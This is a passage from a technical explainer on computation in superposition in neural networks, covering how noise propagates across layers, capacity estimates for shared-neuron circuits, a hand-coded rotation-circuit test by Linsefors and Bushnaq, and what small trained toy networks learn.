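The activations aᵤ and errors εᵤ on the right are those of the previous layer.

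#### Embedding overlap

Inactive circuits have activation 0, so only the z active circuits contribute to the overlap. We need to know how often another circuit shares a position with an active one, and how much it then picks up.

There are T circuits with S positions each, spread over D/d positions, so each position belongs to about TSd/D circuits. A circuit has S positions and therefore shares one with about S²Td/D others. This means that any particular circuit is among them with probability S²d/D. If two circuits share a position, only one of the S copies is wrong, so the average picks up 1/S of the other circuit's value. The mean square of the error from one active circuit is

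(S²d/D) × (1/S²) = d/D

With z active circuits, the typical error on an inactive circuit is √(zd/D). For an active circuit it is √((z − 1)d/D), since a circuit doesn't interfere with itself. S cancels out because more copies make the errors smaller but more frequent.

*Rotations in superposition* uses the slightly more exact value d/D − 1/(ST). The correction makes sense at the other extreme, where there are so few circuits that each can have S copies to itself. T is then D/(dS), and the formula gives zero.

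A better embedding could reduce the average interference only slightly. The lower bound in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* holds for any embedding that linear readouts can recover, and for T circuits of d neurons it is about d/D − 1/T. In the example, the minimum is 0.00036 and this construction has 0.00039, so the typical error would fall only from 0.0199 to 0.0190. Most of the overlap is therefore unavoidable, and the network has to keep it from growing.

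#### Propagation

Each circuit's weights remain in the large network when the circuit is inactive. If a neuron is open, it therefore passes on the errors of all the circuits assigned to it. Suppose that every neuron were open. Each of the T circuits would then contribute an error with mean square d/D times its previous one, and the total error would grow at every layer by a factor of

√(Td/D)

Like the growth factor in the sketch, it is greater than 1 whenever the network uses superposition.

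Noise suppression prevents this growth. If only inactive circuits use a neuron, the correct input from each circuit is zero or negative by the third assumption, since a positive input would make the circuit active. Small errors don't make any of these inputs positive, by the second assumption. Their sum therefore isn't positive, so the ReLU outputs exactly 0 and erases all the noise in the neuron.

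A neuron that an active circuit uses must stay open to let the signal through, so it also lets through noise from the inactive circuits that share it.

#### ReLU switching

The third error adds nothing to the estimate. If a neuron's correct input is −0.05, its output should be 0, but noise of 0.08 raises the input to 0.03 and the output is wrong by 0.03. If the correct input is 0.05 and the noise is −0.08, the neuron outputs 0 and is wrong by 0.05. In both cases the output error is smaller than the noise. The estimates for the other two errors already count all the noise at such neurons, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

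### How the error develops from layer to layer

There is no error at the input. At layer 1, the only error is the overlap. From layer 2 onward, an inactive circuit starts almost afresh at each layer. The ReLU erases most of its old errors, and it receives a new overlap error of about

√(zd/D)

An active circuit keeps its old error and also collects noise from all the inactive circuits that share its neurons. This new noise is about √(Td/D) times the error on an inactive circuit:

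√(Td/D) × √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

The signal of the active circuits has thus made a detour. At one layer it leaks into inactive circuits, and at the next it returns to active circuits as noise. Every later layer adds another contribution of the same size. Their signs are random, so their squares add up, and the error on an active circuit at layer l is about

√((l − 1) · zTd²/D²)

The error grows with the square root of the depth. Without noise suppression, it would grow exponentially.

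Take the layer from before, with D = 10,000, d = 4 and T = 25,000, and let one circuit be active, with activations of size 1. Without sharing, the layer would hold 2,500 circuits, so this is ten times as many. With all constant factors set to 1, the errors are:

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuit | Any circuit without noise suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
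| 3 | 0.02 | 0.089 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 6.3 |

The last column starts from the overlap error on an inactive circuit and multiplies it by √10, or about 3.2, at each layer. The error exceeds the signal by layer 5.

With S = 7, about 490 of the 25,000 circuits share a position with the active circuit at layer 1, and each picks up a seventh of the active circuit's value. The other inactive circuits pick up nothing, so the root mean square error over all inactive circuits is 0.02. At layer 2, the circuits have new positions. Only about ten of the 490 share a position with the active circuit again, and each returns an error of 1/49. With random signs, these ten errors add up to about 0.06.

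Shuffling matters because all 490 circuits would return their noise at layer 2 if they kept their positions. The total noise would then be √490/49, or about 0.45, seven times as much as with shuffling.

A typical error of 0.14 still limits what a circuit can do with continuous values. The forum post *Some costs of superposition* estimates how many levels a network can tell apart by dividing the largest possible activation by the noise. For the example at layer 6, this gives about seven levels. A yes/no value would usually still be readable, but an angle or a quantity would be imprecise.

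### Why experiments with one layer miss the largest error

The inactive circuits already contain errors at layer 1, but these errors reach the active circuits only when the network performs another computation. The largest error therefore first appears at layer 2.

Many toy models of computation in superposition have only one computational layer. Such a network receives exact inputs and never computes on its own noisy outputs, so training doesn't push it to suppress noise. Even if it scores perfectly on the toy task, it may have learned a solution that would fail as part of a deeper network.

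Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that researchers who don't want to build a deep toy model can simply add noise to the input of a single-layer one. The layer then operates under roughly the same conditions as a layer in the middle of a network.

### The worst case

The estimates so far describe typical errors. But a network with 25,000 circuits has to work for the unluckiest of them too.

The overlap error comes from only a few sources, so it can be far above its typical size. An inactive circuit that shares a position with every active circuit receives an error of about z/S, compared with (z − 1)/S for an active circuit. In the example, this worst case is 1/7, or 0.14, and it occurs in each of the 490 circuits that share a position with the active one. Inactive circuits must therefore be unaffected by errors of 0.14, although the typical error is only 0.02. The construction needs several copies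 of each neuron to keep the worst case small, even though S has no effect on the typical error.

For the total error on active circuits, Linsefors and Bushnaq use a rule about bell curves: the largest of n random draws is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. They count one draw for each active circuit on each possible input. If z circuits can be active, the number of draws grows roughly as Tᶻ, whose logarithm is z log T. The worst-case error is then about

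√(z² · T log(T) · d²/D²)

leaving out constants and the number of layers. With one active circuit and 25,000 possible choices, the largest error is about 4.5 times the typical one. In the example this is 0.28 at layer 2 and 0.64 at layer 6, so by then at least one circuit would probably be unreliable.

This bound is less certain than the typical error. The draws aren't independent, because the positions of the circuits are the same for every input. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that only a small part of the error is correlated between inputs if z is much smaller than T. They also treat the error as a sum of very many small contributions, but in the example only about ten circuits return noise at each layer, so a bell curve is a rough approximation.

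### How many circuits fit

For every circuit to work on every input, the worst-case error has to stay below the signal. Up to logarithmic factors, this gives a maximum of about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

A layer of the large network has D² weights, and a layer of one circuit has d². With a fixed number of active circuits, the capacity therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights in the large network, as in the original sketch.

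If the network only has to store the circuits' values, the capacity is vastly larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq derive it from *Some costs of superposition*, which estimates that one active feature disturbs another by at most about √(8 ln m / D) when there are m features. With zd active values among Td, the noise stays below the signal as long as T is less than about

(1/d) · e^(D/(8zd))

Readers of *Some costs of superposition* objected that it applied a bound on the worst pair of features to typical pairs. A typical overlap is only 1/√D, without the bound's extra factor of √(8 ln m). The post's author agreed and suggested using typical overlaps to add up noise but worst-case overlaps to work out how many features fit. The constants in the storage formula are therefore rough, but the exponential growth in the number of features doesn't depend on them. Garg and colleagues have since proved this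 growth for features that linear readouts can recover.

For the layer with 10,000 neurons and one active circuit of four neurons, the different capacities are:

| Requirement | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Every circuit has its own neurons | 2,500 |
| Circuits share neurons, with a worst-case error of 0.5 at layer 6 | About 16,000 |
| D²/(z²d²), without constants and logarithms | 6,250,000 |
| The network only stores the circuits' values | About 10¹³⁵ |

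The formula without constants gives a value almost 400 times the estimate with constants. For one active circuit, *Ping pong computation in superposition* gets close to D²/d² circuits with no error, but only because the input already specifies which circuit is active.

At a fixed noise level, wide networks gain much more from sharing than narrow ones. The typical error depends on Td²/D², which is 0.004 in the example. According to *rotations in superposition*, the framework works in practice below about this value. At this value, T is 0.004 · D/d times the number of circuits that would fit without sharing. With four neurons per circuit, there is no gain at 1,000 neurons, a tenfold gain at 10,000 and a hundredfold gain at 100,000.

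### Why each circuit should use few neurons

In this construction, each circuit uses only Sd of the D neurons, or 28 out of 10,000 in the example. Linsefors expects any network that computes in superposition over several layers to have roughly this property. She argues that a connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. The neurons of an active circuit have to let its signal through, so the only way to limit the noise is to have few such neurons.

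A rough count shows how this works. Without suppression, the mean square of the noise grows by a factor of Td/D at each layer. For noise to pass from one inactive circuit to another, they must share a neuron that an active circuit keeps open. The active circuits keep a fraction zSd/D of the neurons open. The typical size of the noise that inactive circuits pass to one another therefore changes at each layer by a factor of

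√(Td/D × zSd/D)

In the example this factor is 0.17, so the noise dies out quickly. Linsefors and Bushnaq use a slightly different approximation that omits the S, which gives 0.063. Either way, the factor increases with the number of open neurons. It would reach 1 if the active circuits kept a tenth of all neurons open, even if the overlaps between circuits got no larger. Beyond that, inactive circuits would amplify one another's noise.

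The noise could also open neurons that should be closed, if the errors exceed what inactive circuits can tolerate. These neurons then pass on noise, which opens more neurons. The error formulas assume that this never happens, and in the later test the errors grew faster than predicted once it did.

The argument does not imply that few neurons are active at any one time. A network can also suppress noise by combining two ReLUs:

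f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This function is 0 for any x below 0 and 1 for any x above 1. In the upper range, both neurons are active, but a small change in x doesn't change the output. If a network used such pairs in place of single neurons, many of its neurons could be active without passing on noise. Each pair uses two neurons instead of one, but a function with two flat parts may suit some circuits better than a single ReLU, so that they need fewer units. A language model could therefore have many active neurons and still be computing in superposition, depending on how many neurons each circuit uses.

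The argument could fail if a network had a completely different way to reduce noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq think such a method would be difficult to implement with MLP layers alone. They mention that layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations, or the softmax in its attention layers might help, but they have not analysed either.

### From the plain network to a transformer

Each layer of this construction replaces the previous vector. This helps control the noise because the old errors of inactive circuits disappear, whereas they would remain in a transformer's residual stream.

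Linsefors and Bushnaq say that their results can be generalised to networks with residual streams, but that this requires a different embedding from the one in the original sketch, because otherwise the errors spread out of control. They don't describe that embedding or calculate its errors. The square-root growth with depth is therefore an estimate for plain MLPs, and it is unknown whether a transformer could achieve it.

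Li and colleagues give a bound for a simpler case that does have a stream. As in their single-layer result, each logic gate has its own unit with a threshold, so a gate whose answer is no writes exactly nothing. They prove that the gates of all layers work with high probability if the width of the stream is slightly more than

K · ln(Q)/κ

where K is the largest number of active features in the stream when a gate reads it, and Q is the total number of readings. The constant κ measures how far the noise-free readings stay from the threshold. It is 1/16 for the AND of two features with a threshold halfway between the two answers. Suppose that ten features and their 45 true ANDs are in the stream, and that the next layer tests a million pairs. A width of about 12,000 is then enough.

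The number of gates appears only inside the logarithm, because absent results add no noise. But these networks use one neuron per gate, a million in this example, so they have superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The difficulty that Linsefors and Bushnaq address arises only when gates also share neurons.

Their calculation also treats the circuits as independent, and they warn that it may not carry over directly to circuits that use one another's results. It seems to hold even if the width of the circuits changes from layer to layer. It assumes that a circuit active at one layer is active at every layer. In a comment on *rotations in superposition*, Linsefors calls this assumption convenient but unrealistic. She expects that in a real network, earlier computations determine which circuits the later layers use. Those choices would then depend on noisy values, and a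 wrong choice could activate a circuit that should be off.

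## A hand-coded network that tests the bounds

Before Linsefors and Bushnaq published their corrected construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), Linsefors had started checking it by hand-coding the weights of a small network. She found that vague assumptions about the circuits in the mathematics mattered a great deal in practice. She and Bushnaq published the finished test in December 2025 as *rotations in superposition*. Their network held about twice as many circuits as would fit without shared neurons, but noise overwhelmed the circuits after a few layers.

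The weights come from a formula rather than from training, so the test shows how well this construction works, not whether a network could learn it.

### Circuits that rotate a vector

Each circuit holds a two-dimensional vector and an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. At every layer, an active circuit rotates its vector by a fixed angle, which Linsefors and Bushnaq drew at random for each circuit. An inactive circuit should output zero.

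They first tried plain rotations without an indicator. A rotation preserves length, so noise of length 0.05 still has length 0.05 afterward. Inactive circuits would then pass on all their noise, but the construction requires them to output exactly zero whenever their input is small.

The indicator solves this. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

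For an active circuit this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. For an inactive circuit it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 for any small r.

The indicator itself also has to survive noise. Its value in the next layer is

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This function gives 0 for any α below 0.25 and 1 for any α above 0.75, so small errors disappear at every layer.

A single ReLU can't do this. For example, ReLU(2α − 1) removes small errors around 0 but doubles those around 1 at every layer. Any single ReLU that ignores small inputs has the same problem, because it has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance shorter than 1. Its slope is therefore greater than 1, so it amplifies errors around 1.

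So each circuit needs four neurons, two for the vector and two for the indicator. Linsefors and Bushnaq admit that two neurons are a lot for copying one yes/no value, but they wanted to test a general method. The indicator stands in for more complicated logic that would decide at each layer which circuits to use.

### The assumption that proved false

The theory assumed that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The rotation angles are random, but every circuit uses the same weights to read its indicator, so part of the interference always has the same sign.

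In the tested network, each neuron belongs to about 13 circuits. By a rough estimate, when one circuit is active, the original embedding would add about 0.6 to the input of an average indicator neuron in the second layer. This is enough to overcome the bias of −0.5 on the first of the two indicator neurons, so indicators would switch on throughout the network.

Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. They embed the deviations as before. For the average, they use a separate matrix with positive weights between neurons in successive layers that belong to the same circuit, and small negative weights everywhere else. They choose the negative weights so that one circuit's effect on another is zero on average.

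The new embedding also gives each neuron a single bias. If each of the 13 circuits added its own bias to a shared neuron, the total would be so negative that even an active circuit couldn't turn the neuron on. Using a single bias requires all circuits to have the same biases in a given layer. Circuits with different biases can be rescaled to match if the signs agree, but may need up to twice as many neurons if they don't.

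### How many rotations worked

The main test used a network with D = 1,000 neurons per layer and circuits with d = 4 neurons, each copied to S = 6 large neurons. If circuits shared no neurons, 250 would fit. Linsefors and Bushnaq embedded T = 557 circuits, the most their scheme for assigning neurons allows at this size.

They measured the error as the length of the difference between the correct vector and the one they read from the network. The correct vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, so always guessing their mean, which is zero, gives an error of 1. A network can beat this guess and still be inaccurate, since an error of 0.5 at right angles to the correct vector turns it by 27 degrees.

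The table shows for how many of the five rotations the error stayed below 1, and the typical error after five rotations according to their formula for these circuits.

| Active circuits | Predicted error after five rotations | Rotations before the average circuit fails | Rotations before the worst circuit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 3 | 0 |

The formula predicted that the average circuit would beat guessing for all five rotations in every case, but it never did. With one active circuit, the mean squared error after the fifth rotation was at least 1, more than 30 times the prediction.

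The worst-case estimate was also too optimistic. With one active circuit, the rule for the largest of many random errors gives an error of about 0.6 after five rotations, so all 557 circuits should have worked throughout, but at least one failed at the third rotation.

The worst-case results are most reliable for one active circuit, because Linsefors and Bushnaq tested every circuit in turn. For two and three active circuits, they ran 55,700 random combinations, which is at most about a third of all pairs and 0.2% of all triples. As they added samples, the worst errors had nearly stopped growing but still fluctuated a little, and some untested triples may produce larger errors.

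The predicted mean squared error grows by about 0.008 per layer with one active circuit, 0.11 with two and 0.21 with three. The large increase from one to two is due to the indicators. The new embedding reproduces the shared weights exactly for a circuit's own signal, so the shared weights cause no error when only that circuit is active. Signals from other active circuits don't cancel in this way, and the part that passes through the shared weights is stronger than the part that carries the vectors.

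### Runaway noise

The predictions were good at the first layer with one active circuit. They became worse with more active circuits and at later layers, nearly always because they were too low. In the theory, mean squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the measured error grew faster.

Linsefors and Bushnaq think this happens because noise switches on neurons that should be off, which then let more noise through. They call this chain reaction a "seizure". Without it, only the 24 neurons that each active circuit uses would be on. Their measurements support this explanation, since the fraction of active neurons rose above the expected level as the errors grew.

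The indicators of inactive circuits failed first. Such an indicator should be 0, and the step function removes any error up to 0.25. Sharing one position with an active circuit gives it an error of 1/6, or about 0.17, which the step function removes. Sharing positions with two active circuits raises the error to 0.33, which is too large to remove. By a rough count, when two circuits are active, about ten inactive ones should have this larger error after the first layer, so the noise-suppression condition fails almost immediately for them.

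One active circuit can cause the same problem a layer later. Each neuron has only one bias but receives errors from about 13 circuits, and several individually harmless errors can together activate it.

The indicators of active circuits stayed accurate longer. In theory they have no error, because the step resets any value above 0.75 to exactly 1, and in the early layers of the test they had none. Once noise elsewhere in the network passed a critical level, they became unreliable as well.

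With z active circuits and S copies of each neuron, the worst error in the first layer is z/S, so more copies would help. Keeping the error at or below 0.25 requires at least 4z copies, which is 8 for two active circuits and 12 for three. But no two circuits may share more than one position, which limits this network of 557 circuits to at most 11 copies of each neuron, even with a perfect assignment. Linsefors expects the problem to be avoidable in networks with large enough D, T and S.

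### The gap between the formula and a real network

The asymptotic capacity, D²/(z²d²), is 62,500 circuits for this network when one circuit is active. With 557 circuits, less than a hundredth of that, noise destroyed the computation within a few layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq write that it was hard to fit even twice as many circuits as the network could hold without sharing.

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, and the test gives a rough idea of how much they matter. In the comments, Linsefors gave a safe range of T(d/D)² below about 0.004. That range allows only 250 circuits in this network, no more than would fit without sharing. The test with 557 circuits had a value of 0.0089, more than twice the limit.

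In general, the limit exceeds D/d only when the network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit. The tenfold gain it implies at 10,000 neurons is an extrapolation that assumes the limit stays at 0.004 and noise suppression works equally well at that width. Linsefors said the networks she could run on her laptop allow little superposition in the safe range.

Extra layers that only remove noise might let the circuits run for much longer. Linsefors and Bushnaq left them out partly because of the overhead and partly because the designer would first have to restrict the vectors to a fixed set of angles. They thought fitting in many more independent circuits would be very difficult even with these layers, so they suspected that language models memorise facts with shallower or less independent circuits.

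### Whether to store the indicators early

Alex Gibson, who later wrote *Ping pong computation in superposition*, argued in the comments that the main problem is determining which circuits should be active. Once inactive circuits switch on by mistake, the rest of the computation quickly fails.

Gibson first suggested giving each circuit several indicators and averaging them. Linsefors replied that the network already spreads each indicator over six pairs of neurons. She also doubted that extra indicators would make the noise more independent, because the noise is already a sum of many independent contributions.

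Gibson also suggested using T extra neurons to record, before noise builds up, which circuits are active, and preserving this record through later layers. Linsefors pointed out that a network in superposition doesn't have T neurons to spare. The network could instead store the indicators in superposition at the start and copy them from layer to layer. She agreed that this would keep the indicators from failing. The vectors would still collect noise from other circuits, but the noise could no longer switch on circuits by corrupting their indicators.

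Linsefors and Bushnaq chose not to do this because it works only if the same circuits stay active throughout. Their test meets that condition, but Linsefors doesn't expect real networks to. They did try an implementation designed specifically for rotations, and the results looked similar overall, with a somewhat smaller average error.

Gibson thought early decisions could still help, because a list of the few circuits that might be needed would let the network silence all the others, even if some circuits switch off along the way. As evidence that language models do something like this, Gibson cited Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity and control whether it looks up facts about that entity. Gibson added that GPT-2 small has a summary of the previous 50 tokens after its first attention layer, which is enough to tell the topic and style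 of a text.

Linsefors was less convinced that a model knows enough at that point. She expected that a model could sometimes rule out circuits right away but often could not, and that deciding which circuits to run would itself add noise. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model could rule out circuits for other languages at the first layer and still need later results to choose among the rest. How much noise this would remove depends on how many circuits the model rules out early, which neither of them estimated.

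The ping-pong network is an extreme case of Gibson's approach, because its input specifies which single circuit is active. Gibson's later *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a possible way to store a set of several active items. In it, a toy network learned to give each token a binary code and to recover which tokens were present from the combined codes. This resembles a Bloom filter, a standard data structure that switches on a few bits for each item in a set and counts an item as present if all its bits are on. The experiment doesn't include circuits that read the stored set, so it doesn't test whether storing the set this way would prevent runaway noise.

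### Hand-written and trained weights

A hand-coded network can fail because the task is hard or because the design is poor. *Challenge*, a July 2026 post about memorising short sequences, compares these two causes directly on a simpler task. Networks with one hidden layer had to learn random facts, each assigning a label to a pair of input tokens.

The hand-coded design assigns each label a set of neurons, and these sets overlap. The input weights keep all of a label's neurons off for every fact with that label, so the correct label scores exactly 0. The output weights from these neurons to the label are negative, so a wrong label scores below 0 if at least one of its neurons is on. Like the rotation circuits, the design depends on the flat part of the ReLU, where the output stays exactly zero even when the input varies.

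At 90% accuracy, the number of facts the hand-coded networks memorised grew roughly in proportion to their number of parameters, as it did in trained networks. But trained networks of the same size memorised about 9.7 times as many. When the researchers kept the hand-coded input weights and trained only the output weights, the gap fell to about 3.5 times. When every fact had to be correct, the fully hand-coded networks fell further behind as they grew. One of the researchers later reported a lot of success getting AI agents to work on the problem, so the gap may have narrowed since.

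Trained weights might therefore also do better than the hand-coded rotations. The comparison can't settle this, because a network with one hidden layer never computes with its own noisy results. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a trained toy network and leaves open whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers and whether such networks learn anything like error correction.

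## What small trained networks learn to do

Several researchers have trained small networks on tasks with many separate results to compute, then worked out from the weights how the networks did it. Some of these networks share neurons between computations much as the theory proposes. Whether a network does this depends on how it was trained, above all on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Nearly all of these networks have only one layer of neurons and don't have to fit their results into a narrow residual stream, so they avoid the hardest part of the problem.

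### 100 functions from 50 neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs. They used it to test their method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, of which only about one is nonzero on a typical input. For each number xᵢ, it should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

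1. Each input has a fixed random direction of length 1 in a stream with 1,000 dimensions. The stream starts as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its input.
2. The 50 neurons read the stream and add their results to it.
3. The dot product of the stream with direction i gives output i.

The stream already contains xᵢ, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLUs. If each neuron computed one ReLU, 50 outputs would be right and the other 50 would lack their ReLU. The trained network had a lower mean squared error than this baseline. It also handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and several neurons contributed to each output. But its outputs were too small. For an input of 1, the one output examined was about 1.6 instead of 2.

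This looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues chose the more neutral name "compressed computation". They suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than the theory predicts, but their experiments couldn't settle whether it did.

### The advantage came from the residual connection

The random directions overlap slightly, so output i picks up a small multiple of every other active input before the neurons do anything. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the network's advantage depends on these overlaps.

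Let M be the matrix of overlaps between different inputs, with the signs reversed. The stream on its own delivers x − Mx, while the correct output is x + ReLU(x). The neurons have to make up the difference:

ReLU(x) + Mx

They can therefore reduce the error in two ways, by computing ReLUs or by cancelling some of the overlaps. Bhagat and colleagues trained an ordinary one-layer network directly on this target, without a stream, and got the same results as Braun and colleagues. They could then vary M freely.

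An ignored ReLU has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active. A network that ignores half the ReLUs and computes the rest exactly therefore has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Bhagat and colleagues compared their networks' errors with this figure.

- With M set to zero, the network did no better than 0.083 on sparse inputs.
- With small random numbers in M, it beat 0.083 again. Its error fell as the typical size of these numbers rose to about 0.03, and increased beyond that.
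- When they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, its error immediately went back to 0.083. So M doesn't just help training find a better way to compute the ReLUs.

The learned weights also align with M, as the neurons mostly read and write within the 50 of the 100 available dimensions that M amplifies. A plausible reason is that M makes the target larger for some combinations of inputs and smaller for others, so the 50 neurons can fit the combinations with the largest targets and ignore the rest with little added loss. Without M, all combinations matter equally, so favoring some of them would not reduce the loss.

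Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the network. They calculated weights from M alone, and these also beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network. They had derived the 0.083 figure for a target without M, and did not determine how well a network could do on the mixed target without sharing neurons. These gaps may be why their title says "probably".

Their result suggests that in any toy model with a residual stream, interference in the stream can become part of the task. A layer that removes some of that interference may then appear to compute more functions than it does.

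### Why squared error favours ignoring half the functions

Removing the mixing term did not by itself produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons and no residual connection to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, which were each active 2% of the time. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead (the L⁴ loss), it learned all 100 functions about equally well. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers in this dispute.

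The reason is that higher powers punish large errors more. Suppose a network can either make an error of 0.8 on half the functions and none on the rest, or an error of 0.6 on all of them:

| | Errors of 0.8 on half the functions | Errors of 0.6 on all functions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Mean fourth power | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Ignoring half the functions gives a lower loss under squared error, while sharing gives a lower loss under the fourth power. The numbers are only an illustration, but the trained networks behaved the same way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across the functions by its mean. This ratio is 0 if all functions have equal error, and 1 if half have no error and the rest have equal error. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with every higher power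 they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

The even spread of errors is meaningful because the trained network's loss was also much lower than that of the methods tried without sharing neurons. With loss measured by the fourth power of the error, ignoring half the functions gave about 28 times the trained network's loss. Adding a constant to the ignored outputs, the best of these methods, still gave about 26 times the loss. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* accepts both this result and the earlier criticism of the original model.

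Language models are trained to give high probability to the correct next token, not to minimise either of these losses. Their training loss does not directly specify how accurate each internal feature should be, so it is unclear whether training favours sharing neurons, as the higher powers do, or dropping some functions altogether.

### A code of five to seven neurons per feature

The L⁴ network gives each feature a small set of neurons, and these sets overlap. Its input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features. Two features share about 0.6 neurons on average.

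If only one feature is active and its value x is positive, each neuron in its set receives about 0.34x and activates, while the other neurons receive about −0.02x and stay off. If x is negative, the signs reverse, so the feature's own neurons stay off and the others receive only about 0.02|x|. The feature's output is then close to zero, as it should be for a ReLU.

The output weights almost reverse this step, because they are nearly proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. The cosine similarity between the output weights and this pseudoinverse is 0.996. Because the neuron sets overlap so little, the pseudoinverse is close to the transpose of the input matrix, so each feature's output comes mainly from the neurons that the feature activates.

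Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account in several ways.

- They copied the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature. The largest output then always belonged to the second feature, so what identifies a feature is which neurons are active.
- They replaced the output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse, which increased the L⁴ loss by only 15%.
- They described the whole network with its neuron sets and three numbers, namely one value for large input weights, one for small input weights and a scale for the output weights. The loss was 13% above that of the trained network.

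Which neurons belong to which feature mattered little. With randomly assigned sets of five neurons, the three-number description had 1.9 times the trained network's loss. This fell to 1.12 times with a hand-designed assignment in which every neuron served the same number of features and the overlaps were as small and even as possible. Part of the remaining gap comes from the exact sizes of the large weights, which are smaller for neurons that serve more features but also vary for reasons that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't understand.

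The trained network also makes all its outputs too small. When one feature is active, its output rises at only about 0.81 times the correct rate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference. An active feature shares neurons with inactive features and so produces small false outputs for them. Scaling down all the outputs makes the active feature's output less accurate but reduces the false ones, which are far more numerous.

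They think their network is probably an example of the sparse random connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The match isn't exact, because the theory covers ANDs of yes/no features and this network computes ReLUs of continuous values.

### Trained networks for the Universal AND

Networks trained on the Universal AND itself learn a dense circuit instead. Newgas trained networks with 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. He weighted the loss so that pairs with both inputs active counted as much in total as the far more common pairs with one or none active.

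Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron read every input. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which weight they give each input. The readout adds the outputs of two groups and subtracts those of the other two, as in the four-neuron example with weights of +1 and −1.

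This pattern appeared over a wide range of network sizes. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair of inputs, the network spread each AND over all of them. It began to fail with ten or more active inputs, especially if it had no more neurons than inputs. One solution it then found was just a linear readout, which added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4.

Newgas gives two reasons why training prefers the dense circuit, one of which is noise. He estimates that the dense circuit's readout varies less than the sparse construction's when the number of active inputs is well below √M/log²(m), where M is the number of neurons and m the number of inputs. In his main setting this threshold is about 1.5, but three inputs were active. At that size, the formula for the sparse construction also connects each neuron to about 67% of the inputs, so the circuit would hardly be sparse. The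 estimate ignores constant factors and explains little at this scale.

The other reason is weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which Newgas used in training. Ten weights of 0.1 add up to the same total as one weight of 1 but incur a tenth of the penalty. Weight decay therefore favours circuits that use many neurons with small weights over circuits that use a few neurons with large weights.

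The exact weights may not matter much either. When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readout, the network showed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor compared with the random ones. This supports the theorem of Hänni and colleagues that random layers already contain readable ANDs. It also means that Newgas's networks would score fairly well even if their input weights had never been trained.

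### Trained output channels

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for the output channels that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand, in which both inputs of an AND connect to the same set of neurons. One of their networks had 16 yes/no inputs, 16 neurons and one output. They divided the inputs into eight pairs, and the output had to be 1 if both inputs in at least one pair were "yes".

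The pattern is hard to see in the raw weights but clear when the neurons are grouped by the sign of their output weight. Among neurons with a positive output weight, the two inputs in each pair have almost identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both have positive weights to the same six neurons, which also have negative biases. These six neurons form a channel for the AND of the two inputs. Channels overlap, and one neuron belongs to four of them.

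Neurons with a negative output weight help to correct false alarms in a way that the hand-designed construction does not. The two inputs in a pair usually have opposite weights to these neurons, so they cancel when both are present. If only one is present, it can activate the neuron, which then lowers the output. Inputs 3 and 4, for example, are not a pair but share two of the neurons that raise the output, and they also activate a neuron that lowers it.

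Adler and colleagues could work out the task from a network's weights. They matched each input with the other input whose input weights were most similar, ignoring signs. This recovered nearly all the pairs in networks that had enough training data to learn the task well.

The network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have given each AND its own neuron, but it used overlapping channels anyway. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to reach a solution with overlapping channels because there are far more of these than solutions without overlap. Overlap in a trained network therefore does not show that the network has run out of neurons.

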